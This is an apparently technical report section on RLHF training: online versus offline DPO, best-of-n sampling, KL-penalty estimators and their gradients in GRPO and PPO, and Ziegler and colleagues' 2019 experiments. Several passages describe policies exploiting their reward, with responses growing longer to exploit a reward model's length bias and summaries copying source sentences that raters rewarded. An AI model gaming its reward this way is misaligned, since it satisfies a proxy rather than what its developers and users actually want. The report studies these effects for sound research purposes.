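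Comparisons of DPO with PPO or GRPO often change both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, separated the two by training DPO on pairs generated by a copy of its own model. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and, every $s$ training steps, updated the copy that writes responses. Offline DPO never updates this copy, online DPO does so at every step, and semi-online DPO is in between. A checker labelled the mathematics answers as right or wrong. For general instructions, a reward model picked the best and worst of several responses. GRPO used the same rewards, without dividing by response length or standard deviation.

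The table shows accuracy on the Math500 set of mathematics problems and scores from a GPT-4o judge on two instruction-following tests. The mathematics and instruction-following results come from separate training runs.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 39.4 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 61.1 | 43.0 |
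| Online DPO | 58.7 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 59.1 | 54.3 |

Online DPO and GRPO perform similarly, and both beat offline DPO, by a large margin on the instruction task. Most of the gap therefore comes from the source of the responses rather than the choice between DPO's loss and a policy gradient. Fully fresh samples may not be necessary, since semi-online DPO with $s=100$ reached 58.9 on Math500, but the same setting was too unstable for the instruction task.

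The evidence is limited because Lanchantin and colleagues used a single starting model and relied on language models both to supply the instruction rewards and to judge the results. Responses to instructions also grew longer as the policy exploited the reward model's bias towards length, although the checkpoint selection and the AlpacaEval score both corrected for length.

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) analyses the simplest online version, in which each new batch comes from the current policy, and traces its advantage to better coverage. As the policy improves, its samples include more of the good responses needed for comparison. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) questions whether this advantage holds throughout training and examines which response pairs DPO needs at different points.

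Online DPO loses much of DPO's appeal because it has to generate text during training and get labels for the new pairs, usually from a reward model. It still needs no critic, and it trains on only two responses per prompt, so each update takes less memory than one with a whole GRPO group.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling avoids training the policy altogether, since it only picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses from the reference model. To compare the result with $\pi^*$, let $u$ be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response. If ties are negligible, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the highest of $n$ draws has density $n\,u^{n-1}$. This density is also the ratio of the best-of-n probability to the reference probability, so the reverse KL is

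$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(n\,u^{n-1})\big]=\log n+(n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

because $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ for the highest of $n$ draws.

Since $u^{n-1}=e^{(n-1)\log u}$, best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, and it is exactly the optimal policy for the reward $\log u$ with $\beta=1/(n-1)$. It therefore approximates $\pi^*$ for the original reward when the scores increase roughly linearly with $\log u$. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, and it can never make a response more than $n$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

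*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though papers often quote it as an equality. With two equally likely responses, the KL of best-of-n cannot exceed $\log2\approx0.69$, but the formula gives 1.84 at $n=16$ and keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when every response is so improbable that the $n$ samples are unlikely to include duplicates, which is usually true of long answers but not of yes-or-no answers. The forward KL can be much larger. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds it by $n-1-\log n$, which is 12.2 at $n=16$.

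Best-of-n ignores the size of the scores, which can protect it when the proxy reward overrates an answer. In the three-answer example, best-of-4 returns C with probability 0.04 and has a KL of 0.48, a proxy reward of 0.95 and a true value of 0.75. The exponential tilt with the same KL has a higher proxy reward, 1.08, but it returns C with probability 0.17 and has a true value of only 0.23. The protection weakens as $n$ grows, because more batches contain C, and at $n=77$ best-of-n returns C with probability 0.54.

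Beirami and colleagues cite several studies in which best-of-n achieved better win rates against the reference model than KL-regularised reinforcement learning did at the same KL. This is consistent with the optimality of $\pi^*$, because $\pi^*$ maximises expected reward rather than win rate, and a real training run only approximates it.

The main drawback of best-of-n is that it has to generate and score $n$ responses every time someone uses the model, while the KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Ziegler and colleagues trained their sentiment policy to a KL of 10, and best-of-n would need at least 60,000 samples per response to reach that. On-policy training does most of its computation once. Each update also changes what the policy samples next, so it can build on rare successes, whereas best-of-n always starts again from the reference model. Llama 2's developers reduced the computation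 needed at use by fine-tuning the model on best-of-n outputs, which moves the repeated sampling into training.

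## How the KL penalty enters the gradient

Unlike a reward model's score, the KL penalty depends on the policy's weights. Differentiating it adds a term to the gradient, which averages to zero for the plain log-ratio but not for other common estimates of the KL. As a result, some popular training code applies a different penalty from the one in the objective.

### Two terms in the derivative

Let $f_\theta(y)$ be any number computed from a response and the current weights. Its average over the policy's responses depends on $\theta$ in two places, so the product rule gives two terms:

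$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(y)\big]$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues call this the generalised policy gradient theorem in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025). The *sampling term*, $f\,\nabla\log\pi$, accounts for the change in how often the policy writes each response. The *direct term*, $\nabla f$, accounts for the change in $f$ for a fixed response, and is zero when $f$ is a reward model's score.

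For the KL, $f$ is the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The reference model is frozen, so the gradient of the log-ratio is just $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and this averages to zero over the policy's own responses, as in the proof for baselines. Only the sampling term remains:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

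Subtracting $\beta$ times this from the gradient of the expected reward gives the gradient of the whole objective:

$$\nabla_\theta J_\beta(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\Big(r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The quantity in the large parentheses is the shaped reward $R(x,y)$. RLHF can therefore use the ordinary policy gradient, with the shaped reward in place of the score. The program computes $R$, treats it as a fixed number and multiplies it by $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$. Baselines work as before, and a leave-one-out baseline computed from shaped rewards reduces noise from both the penalty and the score.

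The log-ratio is cheap to compute. In Lambert's example code, it takes one pass of each model over the finished response.

### Schulman's three estimators

The log-ratio gives the correct KL on average, but it is noisy and often negative. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, compared it with two alternatives. Let $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$ for a response or token $y$ that the policy sampled. The three estimators are

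$$k_1=-\log u,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\log u)^2,\qquad k_3=u-1-\log u$$

The log-ratio is $k_1$. Half its square is $k_2$, which is never negative but whose average generally differs from the KL. Schulman showed that this average is still close to the KL when the two distributions are close, because both are then approximately the same quadratic function.

The third estimator, $k_3$, adds $u-1$ to the log-ratio $k_1$. This doesn't change the average, because $u$ averages to 1 over the policy's samples, since $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)=1$. The added term, which statisticians call a control variate, usually offsets some of the noise in $k_1$. $k_3$ is never negative either, because $\log u\le u-1$ for every positive $u$.

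Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions, drawing ten million samples for each pair. The table gives each estimator's bias and standard deviation as multiples of the true KL.

| Estimator | Bias, KL = 0.005 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.005 | Bias, KL = 0.5 | Standard deviation, KL = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
| $k_2$ | 0.002 | 1.42 | 0.25 | 1.73 |
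| $k_3$ | 0 | 1.42 | 0 | 1.7 |

$k_3$ looks like the best choice on these figures, but it loses its advantage when the policy rarely produces a response that the reference model writes often, because $u$ is very large whenever that response appears. For example, if the reference model produces two responses equally often and the policy produces one of them 99% of the time, the standard deviation of $k_3$ is about 4.5, compared with 0.46 for $k_1$.

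Schulman's post is about estimating the value of the KL, which researchers log only as a diagnostic in many runs. Training with a KL penalty requires a gradient, and differentiating an unbiased estimator of the KL may not give an unbiased estimator of its gradient.

### The penalty in the reward and in the loss

Subtracting a KL estimate from the reward, as a fixed number, produces only the sampling term of the KL gradient. Adding the estimate to the loss and using automatic differentiation produces only the direct term, because back-propagation cannot pass through the sampling of a token.

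A response of one token shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the token is A or B, the reference model picks evenly, and the policy picks A with probability 0.8. Let $z$ be the logit of A. The derivative of $\log\pi_\theta$ with respect to $z$ is 0.2 when the policy samples A and −0.8 when it samples B. The log-ratios are $\log1.6\approx0.470$ for A and $\log0.4\approx-0.916$ for B, so the true gradient of the reverse KL is

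$$0.8\times0.470\times0.2+0.2\times(-0.916)\times(-0.8)\approx0.222$$

Training descends this gradient, so a positive number moves the policy back towards the reference model. The next table gives each estimator's average value and the average gradient it produces in each position.

| Estimator | Average value (true KL 0.193) | Gradient, in the reward | Gradient, in the loss | Gradient, in both |
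|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 0.193 | 0.222 | 0 | 0.222 |
| $k_2$ | 0.172 | −0.049 | 0.222 | 0.172 |
| $k_3$ | 0.193 | −0.078 | 0.300 | 0.222 |

Using $k_1$ in the reward gives exactly the right gradient. If it is used in the loss instead, its direct term averages to zero, so it contributes no gradient on average but still adds noise of size $\beta$ to every update, as a badly chosen reward baseline does.

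$k_2$ gives the wrong value for the KL divergence, but its derivative is the log-ratio times $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, which is the correct gradient. The penalty can therefore go in the loss either as $k_2$ or as the log-ratio times $\log\pi_\theta$, with the log-ratio held constant during differentiation.

With $k_3$ in the reward, the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference model. B has become too rare, yet its penalty is 0.584 while A's is 0.095, so B becomes rarer still. $k_1$ is negative for B, which gives it a bonus. $k_3$ measures how far a token's probability has moved, but not in which direction. The fault grows as the policy drifts. When A reaches a probability of 0.99, the push away from the reference model is 0.445, while the correct pull back towards it is only 0.045.

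The last column confirms the two-term formula. Using an unbiased estimator in both terms gives the right gradient, even for $k_3$, where each term alone is wrong.

### GRPO's choice and the forward KL

The original version of GRPO puts $k_3$ in the loss. The resulting gradient of 0.300 is the gradient of the forward KL. Differentiating $k_3$ gives $(1-u)\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, the first part of which averages to zero, and

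$$-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$$

Multiplying by $u$ turns an average over the policy's samples into one over the reference model's samples. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives these results for all three estimators when they are differentiated as part of the loss.

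Yunhao Tang and Rémi Munos point out this problem in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*. They use "reverse KL" for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta)$, which this report calls the forward KL. They consider the penalty accidental, because it comes entirely from the control variate. If the estimator were $-\log u+\lambda(u-1)$, its average would be the correct KL for any $\lambda$, but its gradient in the loss would be $\lambda$ times that of the forward KL. So $\lambda$ would control the strength of the penalty, when it should affect only the noise.

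Zhang and colleagues reached a similar result at about the same time but treat the forward KL as a legitimate design. They show that $k_3$ corresponds to an *unnormalised* KL, which adds a term for any difference between the total mass of the two distributions. That term is zero for true probability distributions. Tang and Munos describe such implementations as a bug. The objection is sound if a developer intends the reverse KL, since the formula for the optimal policy then no longer applies. With a forward-KL penalty the best policy is

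$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\lambda-r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is now the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. For the earlier three-answer example, with proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3 and $\beta=1$, the two penalties give very different policies.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.600 | 0.390 | 0.010 |
| Best policy, reverse KL | 0.322 | 0.570 | 0.108 |
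| Best policy, forward KL | 0.199 | 0.193 | 0.608 |

The forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it strongly penalises the policy for dropping A but barely penalises a sixtyfold increase in the probability of C. If the reward model has overrated C, the forward penalty gives much less protection than the reverse penalty at this $\beta$. Part of the difference is due to scale, because the reverse penalty with $\beta=0.5$ also lets the probability of C reach 0.537. But that policy writes A 8% of the time, compared with 20% under the forward penalty.

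### When the direction matters

Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a simple problem with 100 possible actions. With only the penalty and no reward, putting $k_1$ in the loss let the KL rise, because random noise moved the policy and nothing pulled it back. Putting $k_3$ in the loss reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward, the policy trained with $k_3$ converged to the forward-KL optimum instead of the intended one.

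They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the known answer. At $\beta=0.001$, the correct gradient and $k_3$ in the loss produced similar reward at any given KL. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference model that the two gradients were nearly equal. This is consistent with the one-token example, where both gradients are 0.010 if the policy's probability of A is 0.51 instead of 0.8.

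Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the reverse KL between them. When the two models started far apart, the correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the KL, while putting $k_3$ in the loss barely reduced it.

### The effect on later tokens

For a response of many tokens, training code usually adds up a separate KL loss at each position. Even when each loss has the correct gradient for its own position, the gradient of the sum omits the effect of early tokens on the KL at later positions. Changing the probability of an early token changes which continuations the policy generates, and the policy may have drifted further from the reference model on some of these than on others.

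The two-token example from the first section shows the size of this effect. The policy writes A first with probability 0.9, and it differs from the reference model on the second token only after a B. The gradient of the first token's own KL with respect to A's logit is 0.198. But raising A's probability also makes B less likely, which lowers the expected KL on the second token, because that KL is 0.368 after a B and zero after an A. This contributes −0.033, so the true gradient is 0.165. A sum of token-level losses omits this contribution and gives 0.198.

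The complete gradient multiplies each token's $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ by the log-ratios from that token to the end of the response:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\sum_{s=t}^{T}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_s\mid x,y_{<s})}\right)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

The current token cannot affect earlier log-ratios, so they can be left out, which reduces noise. Subtracting $k_1$ from the reward of the whole response includes the later tokens automatically. A token-level loss would still ignore the current token's effect on later text, even if it used the exact KL over the vocabulary at each position.

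GRPO's penalty averages forward KLs between next-token distributions on text that the policy wrote. It therefore also differs from the forward KL of whole responses, which would use text from the reference model.

In the imitation experiment, the complete gradient lowered the KL faster than the best token-level loss. Dropping the earlier log-ratios or adding a leave-one-out baseline made the KL fall even faster.

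### Training language models with each configuration

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared $k_1$ and $k_3$ in both positions in full training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition-style problems in the MATH training set, with $\beta$ equal to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used RLOO, with five responses per prompt, to isolate the effect of the penalty. The rewards were verifiable, so the experiments test how well each penalty works in an optimiser, but not how well it protects against errors in a learned reward. The paper uses "reverse KL" in the same sense as this report.

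| Configuration | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ in the reward | Reverse KL, exact | Stable |
| $k_1$ in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| $k_3$ in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| $k_3$ in the loss | Forward KL, token by token | Stable |

The two failures match the one-token example. Training with $k_1$ in the loss should have behaved like training without a penalty, and some runs did, but Llama was unstable at every $\beta$ except 0.1. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the noise that $k_1$ adds.

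They then compared the two stable configurations on unseen mathematics problems and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Qwen at $\beta=0.05$, $k_1$ in the reward beat $k_3$ in the loss by an average of 6.21% on mathematics and 19.06% on science. For Llama, the gains were 15.94% on mathematics and 3.65% on science. All four figures are relative improvements, not percentage points.

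Another experiment with Qwen tested whether the gradient or the estimator caused the collapse. With $\beta=0.1$ and 150 training steps, using $k_3$ in both the reward and the loss outperformed using it in the loss alone, and gave the best results of any configuration on the science questions. Since training had collapsed with $k_3$ in the reward alone, this is good evidence that the missing gradient term caused the collapse.

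The evidence that an exact gradient produces a better model is weaker. A given $\beta$ does not restrain the policy equally under the two penalties, and Shah and colleagues found that smaller values of $\beta$ improved accuracy under both. $k_1$ in the reward may therefore have performed better partly because it restrained the policy less on these tasks. Tang and Munos compared reward at equal KL and found little difference, although their policy stayed close to the reference model. Shah and colleagues also measured forward KL, which was lower with $k_3$ in the loss, and entropy, which was lower with $k_1$ in the reward. They conclude that neither explains the gap in performance.

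For reverse KL with on-policy samples, putting $k_1$ in the reward is still the sensible default because it is the simplest configuration with the right gradient. Shah and colleagues list settings that select it in common libraries, namely verl, OpenRLHF and SkyRL.

### Samples from an older policy

These results all assume that the responses come from the current policy. When a run takes several steps on one batch, or generates text while training continues, the samples come from an older policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the averages change. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, the average of $k_3$ over such samples estimates neither KL.

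Suppose the policy gave A probability 0.8 when it generated the batch, and training has since raised this to 0.9. The reference model still gives A and B probability 0.5 each. The reverse KL is now 0.368 and the forward KL is 0.511, but the average of $k_3$ over the old samples is 0.593. Weighting each sample by $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{old}}$, which is 1.125 for A and 0.5 for B, changes the average to 0.368, which equals the reverse KL.

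GRPO's clipped reward term includes this ratio, but its KL term does not. Zhang and colleagues identified the omission and proposed multiplying $k_3$ by the ratio. Their correction also repairs the gradient on fresh samples, provided that back-propagation passes through the ratio. The derivative of $\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}k_3$ is

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\big(k_3\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta+\nabla_\theta k_3\big)$$

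and this contains both the sampling term and the direct term. When the two policies are equal the ratio is 1, so it has no effect on the value of the loss, but it still changes the gradient in the one-token example from 0.300 to 0.222.

Zhang and colleagues built the corrected gradients into a method that also clips large ratios and periodically replaces the reference model with the current policy. They use "forward" and "reverse" as this report does, but their reference is usually a recent policy instead of the original model. After 400 training steps, the REINFORCE-style version with the reverse KL scored 50.7% on the 2025 problems of the AIME mathematics competition and the one with the forward KL scored 48.3%, compared with 44.7% for DAPO and 33.5% for GRPO. On the 2024 problems, the forward version scored slightly higher than the reverse one. Because the method changes several things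 at once, these results don't show how much of the gain came from correcting the KL term.

The ratio is manageable for one token, but fully correcting a long response requires the product of all its token ratios, which varies enormously. Shah and colleagues point out that practical methods therefore use token-level ratios or none, so none of their four configurations has an exact gradient on old samples. They tested all four by using Dr. GRPO to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with generation lagging up to 5, 10 or 20 steps behind training. Training stayed stable with either $k_1$ in the reward or $k_3$ in the loss, with $\beta$ at only 0.005. It was unstable with the other two configurations and with no penalty. In a similar run on MATH, $k_1$ in the reward again produced the more accurate model.

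Using $k_1$ in the loss fails because its gradient averages to zero over the current policy's samples. On samples from an older policy, minimising $k_1$ lowers the probability of outputs that the older policy produces more often than the current one, which pushes the two policies further apart.

The loss that Do and colleagues use to match the log-ratio to the advantage builds on $k_2$. It is the average of

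$$\frac{1}{2\beta}\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-A\right)^2$$

where $A$ is the advantage. If $A$ is zero, this is exactly $\beta k_2$, so their loss extends the estimator whose derivative is correct to include the reward. For older samples they multiply the loss by the ratio for the whole response. They note that this corrects the sampling but not the advantage, which still describes the older policy. The ratio also tends to shrink as responses get longer, so the method favours shorter reasoning.

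### Why the reward is the wrong place under GRPO

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, found that training collapsed for three Qwen3 models when they moved $k_1$ into GRPO's reward, which seems an obvious repair. They trace the problem to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

Suppose all four responses to a prompt are correct, their log-ratios are 2, 3, 4 and 5, and $\beta=0.001$. The shaped rewards are 0.998, 0.997, 0.996 and 0.995. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation gives advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, as large as those in a group with both right and wrong answers. Any other positive $\beta$ would give the same advantages, so $\beta$ no longer controls the strength of the penalty in this group. Without the KL term, the group would produce no update.

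This explains why Shah and colleagues could use $k_1$ in the reward without trouble. Neither RLOO nor Dr. GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

Yao and colleagues propose computing GRPO's advantage from the checker's rewards alone and subtracting the penalty afterwards:

$$A_{i,t}=A_i^{\text{GRPO}}-\beta\sum_{s=t}^{T_i}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,s}\mid x,y_{i,<s})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,s}\mid x,y_{i,<s})}$$

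Here $i$ indexes the responses in a group. Each token gets its response's advantage minus a penalty for the token's own log-ratio and all later ones, as the complete gradient requires. The method, called FRPO, adds about ten lines of code and no extra passes through the models. Because the penalty is now part of the advantage, PPO's ratio multiplies it too, which partly corrects for samples drawn from an older policy.

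The table shows how often at least one of 16 answers was correct on the 2025 AIME problems.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 16.8% | 34.2% | 27.5% |
| GRPO, KL in the loss | 18.3% | 50.9% | 22.0% |
| GRPO, KL in the reward | Collapsed | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| FRPO | 20.3% | 42.2% | 45.2% |

FRPO was clearly best for the largest model, where it also scored highest on the other five mathematics benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ordinary loss penalty did better than FRPO on both the 2024 and the 2025 AIME problems, even though its gradient leaves out the effect on later tokens.

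## A complete training loop and its first results

In the original form of RLHF, PPO is the policy gradient method and the KL penalty is part of the reward. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) documents this form in detail. Using openly available Pythia models, it reproduces OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts.

### The four networks

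| Network | What it computes | Weights during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | The responses, and the probability of each token in them | Updated |
| Reference model | The probability of the same tokens before reinforcement learning | Frozen |
| Reward model | One score for the finished response | Frozen |
| Value function | A prediction, before each token, of the reward still to come | Updated |

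All four networks usually start from the same fine-tuned model, but attempts to merge them have gone badly. Ziegler and colleagues tried to combine the policy and the reward model to save computation. This failed because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels to learn from, while the policy trained on two million responses. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) kept the value function separate from the policy, because updates to a shared network could partly destroy the pretrained policy early in training.

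### One training step

1. *Sample.* The program draws a batch of prompts, 512 in Huang and colleagues' runs, and the policy writes a response to each. The program stores the log-probability of every sampled token.
2. *Score.* The reward model reads each prompt with its finished response and outputs a score.
3. *Compare.* The reference model processes the same text. Subtracting its log-probabilities from the stored ones gives a log-ratio for each token.
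4. *Form token rewards.* Every token receives $-\beta$ times its log-ratio, and the last token also receives the score.
5. *Estimate advantages.* The value function makes a prediction before each token, and generalised advantage estimation combines the predictions with the token rewards.
6. *Update.* PPO's clipped objective adjusts the policy, and a squared-error loss adjusts the value function. Huang and colleagues made four passes over each batch. The program then discards the batch and samples a new one from the updated policy.

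Suppose a response has three tokens and a score of 1.5, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the log-ratios are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.5. The advantages in the table are computed with $\lambda=0.95$ and assumed predictions from the value function.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| KL term | −0.02 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Score | | | 1.5 |
| Token reward | −0.02 | 0.01 | 1.45 |
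| Return | 1.44 | 1.46 | 1.45 |
| Value prediction | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| Advantage | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

A token's return is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end of the response. The first token's return, 1.44, is the shaped reward of the whole response. The second token's return is higher because it leaves out the first token's penalty, which the second token could not have affected. The second token gets a small bonus because the policy gave it a lower probability than the reference model did.

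The first token has the largest advantage here because the value function's prediction rose from 1.00 to 1.20 after it, even though almost all the reward arrives at the last token. Lambert's example code then trains the value function to predict the returns, so its targets would be 1.44, 1.46 and 1.45, which already include the KL penalties.

Huang and colleagues observe that a trained value function comes to act like a reward model for each token. The reward model itself cannot score individual tokens, because its training only adjusts the output at the end-of-text token and its outputs elsewhere mean little. For one summary, they ranged from about −7 to 0.2 before the final token, where the output was 0.65.

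For the same reason, a response that reaches the length limit without an end-of-text token has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the policy to finish within the limit. They also turn off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the same weights would give a token a different probability each time, so PPO's ratio would not start at 1 and the log-ratios to the reference model would be unreliable.

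Most implementations also normalise the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation across the batch. Dividing the whole batch by one number scales reward and penalty together and keeps their balance unchanged, whereas GRPO's division within each group can distort a penalty placed in the reward. Huang and colleagues also tested an optional step, dividing the token rewards by their standard deviation, which made summaries shorter and less often preferred. At equal length, summaries did about equally well with or without this step.

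### Two restraints on the policy

PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both compare the policy with an earlier version of itself, and it is easy to confuse them.

| | PPO clipping | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | The policy that sampled the current batch | The reference model |
| When that version changes | Every batch | Never, in the standard method |
| What it limits | Movement within one batch | Total drift since training began |
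| Setting | ε | β |

Clipping does not prevent slow drift over many batches. Suppose a token's probability rises by 20% in every batch, the most that clipping encourages at $\varepsilon=0.2$. After 20 batches the token is 38 times as likely as it was under the reference model, but clipping does not limit this total because PPO's ratio restarts at 1 with each batch. The KL penalty does grow with the total change. At $\beta=0.1$, the penalty on that token rises from 0.02 after the first batch to 0.36 after the twentieth.

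The KL penalty does not prevent a sudden jump in the policy, because the program computes the log-ratios in step 3 and holds them fixed throughout step 6. The penalty for a batch stays the same however far the policy moves during several passes over it, and only clipping responds to the movement.

Some descriptions of PPO add to the confusion by using "reference policy" for the policy that sampled the batch. Lambert's example code also logs an approximate KL during the update, which measures how far the policy has moved from the sampling policy, not from the frozen copy.

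### An adaptive β

The policy can drift by different amounts in runs with the same $\beta$. Ziegler and colleagues found that changing the random seed sometimes led to quite different final KLs, which made runs hard to compare. Huang and colleagues trained four policies with 1 billion parameters at $\beta=0.05$, changing only the seed, and two reached KLs of about 50 and 85. Those two also earned higher shaped rewards, but GPT-3.5 rated their summaries better than human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

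For some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL and let a controller adjust $\beta$ during training:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t)$$

Suppose the target is 6 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural, and the observed KL is 9. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so it multiplies $\beta$ by 1.02. A $\beta$ of 0.1 becomes 0.102. If the observed KL were 3, the controller would multiply $\beta$ by 0.98. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so one noisy KL estimate has little effect, and doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 adjustments.

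The controller removes the need to match $\beta$ to the scale of the reward. If every score doubled, it would raise $\beta$ until the KL returned to its target. However, it lowers $\beta$ whenever the KL is below the target, which pushes the policy toward the target KL even if the best policy is closer to the reference model.

### Ziegler and colleagues, 2019

Ziegler and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on four tasks. In the two style tasks, the model continued passages from books, and raters chose the most positive continuation in one and the most vividly descriptive in the other. The controller's KL target was 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for description.

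After training on 5,000 comparisons for each task, raters preferred the trained model to the original 88% of the time on sentiment and 86% on description. Training on 20,000 comparisons brought no clear further improvement. On sentiment, the policy trained on human labels won 77% of comparisons against one trained on the output of a product-review classifier.

The other two tasks were summarising Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The researchers fixed $\beta$ at 0.03 and 0.1 for these tasks. With 60,000 labels, the policy beat a supervised model 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 80% on news. It also beat the human-written reference summaries 96% and 84% of the time, which the researchers found worrying.

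The policy had learned to copy whole sentences from the source, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. It was somewhat selective, beginning its summary with a post's first three words 28% of the time overall but almost never when the post opened with a greeting such as "hi". Even so, raters slightly preferred summaries made by taking the source's first three sentences.

The researchers told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. They checked 30 Reddit summaries from each model and judged 26 of the policy's accurate, compared with only 8 of the supervised model's. Accuracy does not explain why raters also preferred copying to the human-written summaries. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters mainly checked for copying because it let them work quickly.

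Reinforcement learning that began from the supervised model produced far less copying, 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. But the resulting summaries were less accurate, and raters preferred the copying policy at least 74% of the time. The optimisation worked, but the raters rewarded something different from what the researchers wanted. A different $\beta$ could only have changed how strongly the policy followed the raters.

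### Online and offline labels

A reward model trained only on GPT-2's original output may score responses inaccurately once training changes the policy. Ziegler and colleagues therefore compared offline training, in which raters labeled only the original model's responses, with online training, in which raters kept judging the current policy's responses and the program retrained the reward model 19 times during the run.

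The two did equally well on style. On summaries, the paper's results table shows that raters preferred the online policy 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news, although the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. The evidence for online labels is only suggestive, because training runs varied a great deal. On Reddit posts, for instance, the policy trained with 60,000 labels won only 40% of comparisons with one trained on 30,000. Ziegler and colleagues say that a similar gap in the ROUGE scores could be largely noise.

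Online training was also difficult to run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and by the time anyone identified a careless rater, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. As a compromise, Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting a large batch of comparisons, training the reward model, training the policy with the reward model frozen, and then repeating the process.

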